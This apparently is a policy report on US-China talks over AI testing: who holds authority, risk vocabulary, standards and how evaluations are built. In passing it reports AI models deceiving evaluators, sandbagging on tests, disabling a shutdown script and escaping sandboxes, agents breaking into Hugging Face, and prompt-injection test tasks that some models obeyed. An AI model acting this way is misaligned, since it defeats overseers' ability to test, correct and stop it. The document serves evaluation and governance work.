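Trump makes the final decisions, and his new chief adviser on AI is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti names the Force's other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research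 and the director of the federal personnel office. Neither Bessent nor Lutnick is among them. Clayton is also running the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a new director. The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Until then, American negotiators can't say with much confidence what that oversight will be.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope the arrangement will bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. If the testers had access to the president, the gap between expertise and authority would narrow, but Chinese evaluators would have less reason to trust their results.

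### Who does what in Beijing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of AI services. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led it since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards, while the science ministry funds research and has sent a vice minister to international safety meetings. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework.

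*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese bodies that resemble Western AI safety institutes, recommends two of them for work on evaluations. One is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution whose SALAD-Bench test covers whether AI systems will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The other is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry that has evaluated other organizations' AI systems since 2018.

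The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which introduced itself internationally around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Foreigners looking for a Chinese equivalent of CAISI may turn to it, but it does no testing itself. It can help an American find the right person, though a request for test results would have to go to one of its members. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to it and makes its participation awkward.

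He Lifeng negotiates for China because he is the vice-premier responsible for trade with the United States, but the bodies he would need to carry out a testing agreement answer to other leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Ding Xuexiang oversees science policy, and Zhang Guoqing has influence over industry through the industry ministry. He Lifeng can bring a proposal back to Beijing, but he probably can't order the CAC to adopt it. The foreign ministry is even weaker because it lacks the rank to direct these bodies and the technical staff to assess a model.

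This table lists American posts as of late November 2026. The Chinese entries come from Asia Society's mid-2026 account, though He Lifeng was still Bessent's counterpart in November.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tests models | CAISI; NSA for hacking ability; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory; CAICT |
| Regulates or sets standards | No licensing body for models; NIST for standards; Commerce for exports | CAC; industry ministry; TC260 for standards |
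| Negotiates | Bessent | He Lifeng, with the commerce and foreign ministries |
| Decides | Trump, advised by Clayton's Force | Xi, with Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang among those below him |

### What each government can demand of its developers

China can compel its companies to do more. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, it may have to file the service with the CAC and pass a security assessment. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, stresses that these duties apply when a company offers a service to the public. A company that only publishes a model's weights may not clearly count as offering one.

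The required tests also have limited value for assessing the dangers the two governments want to discuss. According to the 2024 review, TC260's standard for testing AI outputs covered bias, privacy violations and political control of content. An early draft had mentioned deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard omitted such long-term risks. TC260 has since written about models that deceive their evaluators, but only in voluntary guidance.

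The United States is better at testing for these dangers but can't require the tests. Under the June order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

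Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had completed the framework but had not disclosed the document or the measures it would use. The White House had still not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Critics also complain that the government will review only closed models, leaving out the open Chinese models that many Americans use.

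Washington does have cruder ways to control developers. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. When Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, Clayton said the government "immediately told" the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton's task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Such pressure can be very effective after something goes wrong, but it is hardly a testing policy that an official can offer Beijing.

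Suppose the two governments agreed that every advanced model must pass a hacking test before release. Bessent could only promise to ask American companies to comply, and the NSA couldn't tell Beijing what score it considers dangerous without revealing part of a classified test. He Lifeng could promise to recommend a hacking test for Chinese chatbots, but a Chinese developer might avoid it by publishing a model's weights without offering a chatbot. Some of the most dangerous models could therefore go untested even if both men kept their promises.

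Each side would do better to promise things its own officials can do. CAISI could explain an unclassified test and name someone to answer questions about it. The CAC could describe what its filing checks cover and which releases fall outside them. These promises are small, but each side would quickly see whether the other had kept them.

Embedded evaluators could eventually allow a stronger promise. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories with the same access as employees, so they could check during training whether a model had reached an agreed level of danger. Anthropic committed to the idea and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither American nor Chinese law requires embedded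 evaluators. Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data, but no outside evaluator has a right to stay in the laboratory while the company builds a model.

If the idea spread, an American official could say that someone independent had checked a model before its developer finished it. Beijing might be slow to copy the arrangement, because Amodei combined it with calls to block chip sales to China and stop unauthorized distillation. Zhao expects Chinese officials to judge such a package by its effect on competition as well as on safety. The arrangement would be easier for them to accept without the measures aimed at China.

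### Choosing a format

Only official talks can commit a government, but they offer almost no deniability, so officials tend to stick to cleared statements. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent planned to talk to He about standards for testing advanced models. In an interview after the trip, Bessent spoke about military decisions and chips, and Reuters' report of it doesn't mention testing.

Delegates to official talks can also reveal more than they intend. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, who values talks because they show "where China is going" and what its vulnerabilities are. Chinese officials can read her remarks and presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so each side should assume that the other will write down everything it says.

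Governments can disown talks between non-officials, known as track II, much more easily than official talks. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Britain, Beijing, Venice and elsewhere. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed joint statements at these meetings on "red lines" that AI development should not cross. Neither could commit Beijing to anything, but both belong to circles that advise the government. Track 1.5 talks also include officials attending in an unofficial capacity, which gives the scientists a more direct route to people in power.

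Participants in track II dialogues can leak information because they are free to talk. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, write that a participant might reveal how capable a country's AI is, either deliberately to build trust or accidentally while answering an innocent question about which research her laboratory is funding. They recommend subjects that people can discuss without private technical details, such as lessons from regulation and from outside audits.

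Exchanges between laboratories bring together the people who know most about the models, but they also carry the greatest risk of leaks and capability spillover. A company can call such a visit private, though this is less convincing when the laboratory is government-backed. Public events are the safest version because the audience hears only what speakers have chosen to publish. In 2023 and 2024, BAAI included a safety forum in its annual conference, with talks by foreign experts including Stuart Russell and Google DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna. Private exchanges between American and Chinese developers would be hard to arrange now because several Chinese companies face accusations of distillation.

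A third country or an international body can give both sides an occasion to meet. Shortly before the September talks, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina. The Americans were hosting, but because it was a G20 meeting, neither man had to present their conversation as a bilateral summit. A neutral host could give evaluators a similar occasion, and institutes in several other countries have already tested models together. However, the host would hear much of what the two sides said and would have its own secrets and interests.

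Attending the same international summits is also not enough. Asia Society writes that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with the Chinese safety researchers there. Some international bodies are also not neutral. China wants to base a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Trump is unlikely to accept it as a venue.

Official talks with evaluators in the delegations seem best for a first exchange on testing. Scientists could try out the agenda beforehand at a track 1.5 meeting, where a bad idea wouldn't embarrass anyone.

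### A delegation for one session on testing

A two-day session could cover how to test whether a model tries to evade human oversight. Guest and Williams include the technical details of such tests among their lower-risk topics, and both countries need the answer. Five people from each side would be enough, plus interpreters who have studied the technical vocabulary. This is a suggestion, and neither government has announced such a session.

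| Seat | United States | China | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Senior Treasury official with written authority from Bessent | Vice-minister from He's trade team | Agree on follow-up |
| Tester | Career evaluator from CAISI | Evaluator from Shanghai AI Laboratory | Explain and question the method |
| Standards expert | NIST measurement scientist | TC260 member who has worked on AI safety | Record terms and scoring rules |
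| Domestic policy | Member of Clayton's staff from outside the intelligence agencies | CAC official who handles filings | Say whether the method could be used at home |
| Lawyer | Commerce export-control specialist | Specialist in data and secrecy law | Stop discussion of restricted material |

The American tester should be a career evaluator because CAISI's directors have changed so often. The Chinese tester comes from a laboratory that both builds and tests models, so the Americans may reasonably prefer someone from CAICT, who would have less of a conflict of interest but might also have less expertise. AI companies can answer written questions through the testers without sending their own engineers. The NSA, China's Ministry of State Security and both armed forces should not attend a first session, since their presence would make everyone else say less.

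A week before the meeting, the chairs should exchange a page stating what each can decide in the room, what must go back to the capital, and who will reply by what date. If the replies never come, the delegation lacked authority. A lack of expertise will show much sooner. The testers can begin by grading the same ambiguous answer from a fictional model and explaining their grades, which a diplomat relying on a briefing paper will struggle to do.

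## Agreeing on risk terms and standards

Even a well-chosen delegation cannot compare test results until both sides use the same words for the same things. The two governments have not yet agreed on a name for their dialogue. After his September talks with Xi, Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" calling the technology "super intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could keep discussing the question as the technology developed.

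That answer lets the Americans keep their term without committing China to it. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the governments only talk, but it would matter in a written rule. If they promised to report every serious failure of a "super intelligence" system, the promise would cover an ordinary chatbot under the Trump administration's use of the term, but might cover no existing system under most researchers' use.

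### Safety, control and incidents

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes a translation problem because it means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking engineers usually separate safety work, which prevents a system from causing harm by accident, from security work, which protects it from attackers. When the standards committee TC260 published its first AI framework in 2024, DataGuidance's *China* (2024) called it a "safety" framework in the headline and a "Security" framework in the first sentence. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, the English text in Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI policy, uses "safety and security" for the same word.

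*Anquan* can also include political security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes Chinese standards, issued in the name of AI safety, that support the Communist Party's control of information. An American official who signs a pledge to cooperate on AI *anquan* could therefore find that the Chinese text covers censorship. Negotiators can avoid this by naming the harm, for example "accidental damage by an AI agent" or "theft of model weights".

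"Loss of control" has at least two meanings in China alone. The 2024 framework described a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control, according to Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report. But in May 2026, three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports. This second meaning could include an agent that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop.

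The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, relied mainly on that code for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), so the European wording may reach American developers too. If the United States and China define the term differently, an American official could report no loss of control in a year while a Chinese official reports forty cases of the same behavior.

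The word "incident" is just as vague. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested that the two governments would likely notify each other if an agent gained unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI.

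During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Triolo and Sisson would presumably count that as an incident. Chan might not, since the break-in did no damage comparable to closing a hospital. The two governments would have to agree on whether such cases count as incidents before they could set a threshold for notifying each other.

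Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritize them differently. If he is right, a shared vocabulary should be fairly easy to produce, because the drafters would seldom have to change anyone's mind about the dangers.

### Liu Chong's proposal

Liu Chong wants the official dialogue to begin by agreeing on terms for AI risks. He directs a center for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal on 30 September, a few days after the Washington summit, and Choi summarized it for Korean readers in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

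Liu wants governments, companies and researchers to agree on how much independent action makes an AI system dangerous, which model behavior counts as a security incident, and when a growing risk should make developers slow or stop training. He does not think this requires the two countries to adopt the same industrial policy or to share core technology or model parameters (weights). In his view, they could even compete more fiercely while keeping a minimal system for managing risk.

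Liu also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology changes so quickly. He would replace abstract red lines with responses that strengthen as the risk rises. For example, if a model behaved differently whenever it recognized a test, its developer might at first only have to record this. If the behavior persisted, outside testers might examine the model. If the model also hid its mistakes from users, the developer might have to cut off the model's access to email and files.

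Some Americans want to start in the same place. In May, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that talks should develop a common understanding of AI before negotiating specific outcomes. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* that the September dialogue establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

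American negotiators would probably object to Liu's view that American companies should take the lead in disclosing information about risks, since this would burden them more than Chinese companies. Liu's reason is that many of the most advanced American models are closed, so outsiders cannot inspect them. But the negotiators could accept his three questions without agreeing with him about who should disclose first.

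Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms. U.S. and Chinese officials could start by marking where those reports already agree.

### Graded levels and fixed red lines

Liu's colleague Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, takes a somewhat different view. Li wrote after the September summit that the two countries could draw clear red lines around high-risk behavior. Li also suggested, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, that red lines agreed among many countries could limit how intense the rivalry becomes. Liu's preference for levels is therefore not necessarily a settled Chinese position, despite CICIR's links to the security ministry.

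Fixed lines have advantages. Everyone knows beforehand what will trigger a response, so a company with billions of dollars at stake has less room to argue. Under a graded system, a government can keep deciding that a risk has not reached the next level. Some acts may also be too dangerous to allow at any level. Scientists at the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety included autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without permission, and deception of regulators among their red lines.

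The computing power used to train a model is the easiest basis for a risk threshold because developers can calculate it from their training records, but such a threshold goes out of date. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, South Korea's AI law uses roughly 10²⁶ calculations as a reference point for high-performance systems, and TC260 has a special tier near the same level. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a future model well below the threshold could be as dangerous as one above it today. A threshold based on what a model can do should last longer, although it depends on tests in which the model may try to deceive its evaluators.

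Liu's third question also weakens his case against red lines, because if both governments decide when a developer must stop training, that decision is a red line. The best arrangement is probably a scale with a few fixed prohibitions at the top. Some Chinese researchers already use "yellow lines" as early warnings before "red lines". Officials should write down the response to each level before an incident happens. The scale fails if a government lowers its rating of an incident after learning which company caused it.

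### What the national documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents they had collected in April 2024. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted passages by the risk they discussed, and rated the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy.

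Transparency was one of the strong matches. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word to mean how much information about a system and its outputs is available to a user, while a TC260 standard requires companies to disclose certain facts about their models. The two are similar enough to discuss together, but a company could satisfy one and fail the other.

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and about twice as many of the documents were Chinese as American. The American evidence also relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Trump's officials tend to avoid the word "safety". The study is good evidence that the two countries shared many concerns in 2024, but weaker evidence of what their officials would sign now.

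China's TC260 has also updated its framework, publishing a new edition every September since 2024. The 2025 edition added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the third edition on 14 September 2026. A research institute and a technical center that work for China's internet regulator helped draft that edition.

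The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. He thought companies that followed it would also earn more trust from customers.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, in January 2023. It gives organizations a method for finding their own risks, in four parts called govern, map, measure and manage, and lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. TC260's document, by contrast, mainly lists dangers and matches them with countermeasures. The table compares the two documents on three behaviors that worry researchers in both countries, and on one risk that only the Chinese document lists.

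| Risk | TC260 framework 3.0 (2026) | NIST framework (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of evaluators | Named: a model may deceive evaluators or hide its real abilities | No equivalent entry; general advice to check that test methods work |
| Escape from test environments | Named: a model may break out of isolation and enter real systems | No equivalent entry; general advice on security and on deactivating faulty systems |
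| Self-improvement | Mentioned in the preface as a trend that requires vigilance | No equivalent entry; general advice to track emerging risks |
| Foreign export controls | Named as a supply-chain risk | No equivalent entry; covers risks from other companies' software and data |

NIST wrote its framework more than three years before TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), when agents were not yet in wide use, and did not try to list every danger. TC260 could draw on recent cases, including a model that disabled a shutdown script and models that deliberately performed worse once they recognized a test. The gaps in the American column therefore do not show that American experts care less about these behaviors. For a closer American match, negotiators would need newer material from CAISI and from companies' safety policies.

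TC260 lists export controls as a risk, accusing "individual countries" of using them and technology monopolies to cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* also found ideological security and "cognitive warfare" in the Chinese framework but not in American documents. Washington will not accept its own chip rules as an AI safety risk, so a shared glossary should leave such entries out and record that the two sides disagree.

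American terms can change for political reasons too. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. A joint glossary that relied on the framework for those terms would have lost some of its American definitions.

The two countries may also grade the same risk differently. TC260 grades risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed, and matches countermeasures to the grade. OhmyNews reports five grades and says the American debate concentrates on how powerful a model is. An unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills would rank high on an American scale but might rank lower on the Chinese one because almost nobody uses it yet. Liu's graded levels resemble the Chinese system, so American negotiators should check what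 the levels measure before accepting the idea.

### From a draft term to an international standard

Drafters of a common standard might first define deception of evaluators as "behavior in a safety evaluation that gives evaluators a false picture of what a model can do or has done". This definition is too broad, because it includes a model that misunderstands a question. They could narrow it by counting the behavior as deception only if the model acts differently when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. They should write the Chinese and English versions together, since a later translation could bring back the kind of ambiguity that *anquan* causes.

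Self-improvement also needs a narrower definition. The Chinese study *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) examines how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. Some people would call that self-improvement, while others would reserve the term for a model that helps train its successor. A government that used the first definition would find self-improvement in many ordinary products.

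Both sides can test a definition before signing it. An American and a Chinese team would separately classify the same dozen hypothetical cases and then compare their answers. If they disagreed about four of them, the definition would not be ready, even if both governments liked the wording.

The next step is a table that places each term beside the closest passage in each country's documents and marks the match as full, partial or absent. The table needs common headings. In an article for CISS, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests the three used by the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Deception of evaluators would come under malfunctions, although TC260 lists it under the inherent risks of models. Neither country would have to reorganize its own framework.

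The two governments could use such a glossary immediately. To make it an international standard, they would take it to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee that two international standards organizations run together. Both countries belong to it through their national standards bodies. TC260 also wants countries to align their standards, but it emphasizes China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. SC 42 is a more realistic venue because the United States is already a member and runs its secretariat.

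The committee already has a standard AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, but its definitions don't always fit this problem. The standard uses "autonomy" only for systems that can change their own goals or intended use without outside control. An agent that breaks into a website while pursuing the goal its user gave it might not count as autonomous, so Liu's "dangerous autonomy" would need its own definition.

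A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five must agree to work on it. Experts then revise the text through several drafts. To pass, a late draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Each country has one vote, so the United States and China could not pass or block a definition on their own. The process often takes about three years.

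ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, so each country would still have to decide whether to adopt an agreed definition. China often turns international standards into national ones, sometimes with changes, and NIST could refer to the definition in its own guidance. Each side should compare the other's published version with the agreed text, because a small change could alter which models the definition covers.

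### Definitions, tests and certificates

Agreeing on a definition is much easier than agreeing to trust each other's tests. If American and Chinese evaluators shared a definition of escape from a sandbox, the closed environment that holds a model during a test, they would use the same name for the same event, but they might still test for it in different ways. A shared test standard would also specify the tasks, the tools the model may use and the scoring, so that two competent laboratories testing the same model should get similar results.

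**Mutual recognition** goes further still, because each country would accept the other's certificates without repeating the tests. Each would have to trust the honesty of the other's laboratories as well as their methods.

Two countries can use the same standard without recognizing each other's certificates, as has happened with computer security products. China has adopted the text of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating these products, as a national standard. But it does not belong to the arrangement under which the United States and about 30 other countries recognize each other's certificates. If the US and Chinese governments do not accept each other's certificates for firewalls, they are unlikely to accept them for advanced AI models any time soon.

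Companies can already obtain certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization. The *AI Governance Handbook* lists it alongside ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Negotiators should not present a 42001 certificate as proof that a particular model will stay in its sandbox, because it confirms only that a company has procedures for managing AI.

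Mutual recognition would be premature even if the two governments trusted each other, because there is little to recognize so far. The United States does not license AI models. In China, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical center, told state media that the country urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

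### Delay and commercial advantage

An international standard that takes three years to develop could be obsolete before the final vote, which is a good reason to leave out numerical thresholds and lists of dangerous models. Definitions should last longer, because "a model hides its abilities during a test" will mean the same thing when models are much stronger. The bilateral glossary can also change faster than the international standard. TC260 revises its framework every year, and the two governments could review their terms every year too.

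China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India. If the two countries wait until its terms bind Chinese companies, Chinese officials will find it harder to change them for the sake of an agreement with Washington.

The worry about commercial advantage also has a precedent. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI, which foreign manufacturers could implement only by working with selected Chinese companies. The United States objected, China suspended the requirement in 2004, and ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006. Li raises a similar worry about AI, warning against turning technical and safety standards into weapons or dividing them between blocs.

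A shared definition gives either country less room to gain an advantage than a wireless standard does, because it contains no patented technology that competitors must buy, but it can still favor one side. Defining a dangerous model as one its developer cannot recall would mostly affect Chinese companies, which release many open-weight models, while a definition based on secrecy would mostly affect American laboratories. TC260 criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards.

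Each side could therefore apply a proposed definition to its own leading models before offering it, and share the results. If an American definition covered six Chinese models and no American ones, the Chinese delegation would have good reason to suspect that it was written to single out Chinese models.

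## Exchanging test methods and comparing results

Applying a shared definition to a model requires testing it, and two competent teams can get very different results from the same model. An American official who hears that a Chinese model "passed" therefore learns little until she knows how the Chinese team built the test.

### How an evaluation is built

Evaluators first decide what to measure. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, advises them to define it precisely and to state what they have left out. Two testers who measure different things can accurately report opposite results for the same model. In July 2026 CAISI examined whether GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help with hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused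 most of 30 single requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a known software flaw.

The next choice is which tasks to use. Tasks that every model solves are useless for comparison. All five models in CAISI's July results scored 95% or more on each of its three sets of high school mathematics problems. Public tasks are also less reliable because a developer may have trained its model on them, perhaps by accident. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. CAISI (2026) reported in May that they scored 44% and 60% on PortBench, a private set of programming tasks that it wrote itself. The two sets test different skills, so the wider gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the science questions.

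Evaluators also write the prompt and decide which tools the model may use. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt. Evaluators often try several prompts, because a bad one can make a model look less capable than it is. NAAIMES advises them to experiment on separate tasks and keep the final ones unseen. Adjusting prompts on the same tasks used for the reported score tends to inflate it.

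A single setting can affect scores even more. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two unnamed open-weight models on 79 hacking puzzles. The testers varied the **temperature**, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered one model's average score on the same puzzles by about 39%. The other model's score hardly changed, possibly because its remaining settings already limited the randomness.

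Test results also depend on whether a model's safeguards are on. CAISI tested American models without their outer safeguards when it measured ability, and with them when it measured refusals. Anyone who applied the ability results to the public versions of these models would think them far more dangerous than they are.

The number of attempts matters because models don't give the same answer every time. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts to take over a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished once (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A team that averages would report a 10% success rate, while a team that counts any success would report that the model can do the task. Even a model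 that solves a task in only 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Counting any success makes sense when the concern is an attacker who can keep trying, and averaging makes sense for a product that has to work the first time.

Testers then have to score the answers. A computer can check whether a program runs, but deciding whether an agent handled private data safely takes judgment. Testers often give that job to another AI model, called a judge, because human graders are slow and expensive. NAAIMES advises testers to compare the judge's scores with human scores on a sample of answers.

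Finally, the report should state the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the margin of error, and the testers should keep complete logs. Even careful teams leave gaps in their reports. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark. About two weeks later, its joint report with the British institute gave the same model 24% on the same benchmark and did not explain the change. Allies can clear up such a difference by email, but rivals could easily suspect manipulation.

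### Four levels of exchange

Two governments can share a test without sharing all of it. The table lists four levels, from least to most revealing.

| What changes hands | What the other side learns | What the sender gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Written method | How the sender defines a risk, sets up a model and grades it | Which risks it takes seriously and which it neglects |
| Public tasks and code | How to repeat the test exactly | Very little |
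| Summary results | Roughly how capable or safe the tested models are | For unreleased models, how far its developers have got |
| Private tasks | Exactly what the sender looks for | The test itself, and sometimes a usable method of attack |

Sharing written test methods would be enough to fulfill Bessent's stated hope of exchanging "best practices" on testing. Chinese evaluators can already read much of this material, including the NAAIMES guide, because it is public. In a meeting, evaluators could also explain their choices, such as why a team allows ten attempts rather than one.

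If one country publishes its test tasks and code, the other can repeat the test without asking for help. The British-led hacking tests that Seah and colleagues describe used code that CAISI had published, although the United States did not take part. Chinese evaluators could use the same code. But developers can train on public tasks, so high scores on them become less convincing over time.

Summary results are more sensitive for unreleased models than for open-weight ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so sharing its score reveals almost nothing secret. But a rival could learn from an unreleased model's score how large the other country's lead is. The two sides could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a model is above or below an agreed level, though this would hide small changes.

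Private tasks stop being useful once a developer has seen them, because it can train its model to pass them, and the sender can't take them back. Some are also dangerous in themselves, particularly in biology. To judge the quality of each other's private tests, the two sides could exchange about ten harmless tasks that they no longer use.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The network that wrote the guide has run three joint exercises. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). China is not among its members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

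Before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on a single model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls this trial a "proof-of-concept". A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it and six other members took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

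The third and largest exercise tested agents. The same nine members took part, again without the United States. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The teams tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, on 156 tasks in English and translated the tasks into eight other languages, including Mandarin. Some tasks asked the agent to commit a crime. In others, the request was innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. Other innocent requests were easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

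The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Seah and colleagues note that the best results in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop only suggests that agents are harder to make safe. A "fail" could mean that the agent committed fraud, refused a harmless request or couldn't work its tools.

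Comparing results across languages was also difficult. One task told the agent to pose as a phone company and ask a customer for a payment PIN through a fake link. Both models refused in English but complied in Telugu, an Indian language. In Farsi, though, the models sometimes looked safer than in English. The Canadian team thought the models were too poor at Farsi to follow the malicious instructions, and expected the apparent safety to disappear as the models improved.

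Two other models served as judges. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but in Mandarin both were stricter. American and Chinese teams that relied on such a judge could therefore wrongly conclude that models behave worse in Mandarin, when the judge had only graded Mandarin more harshly.

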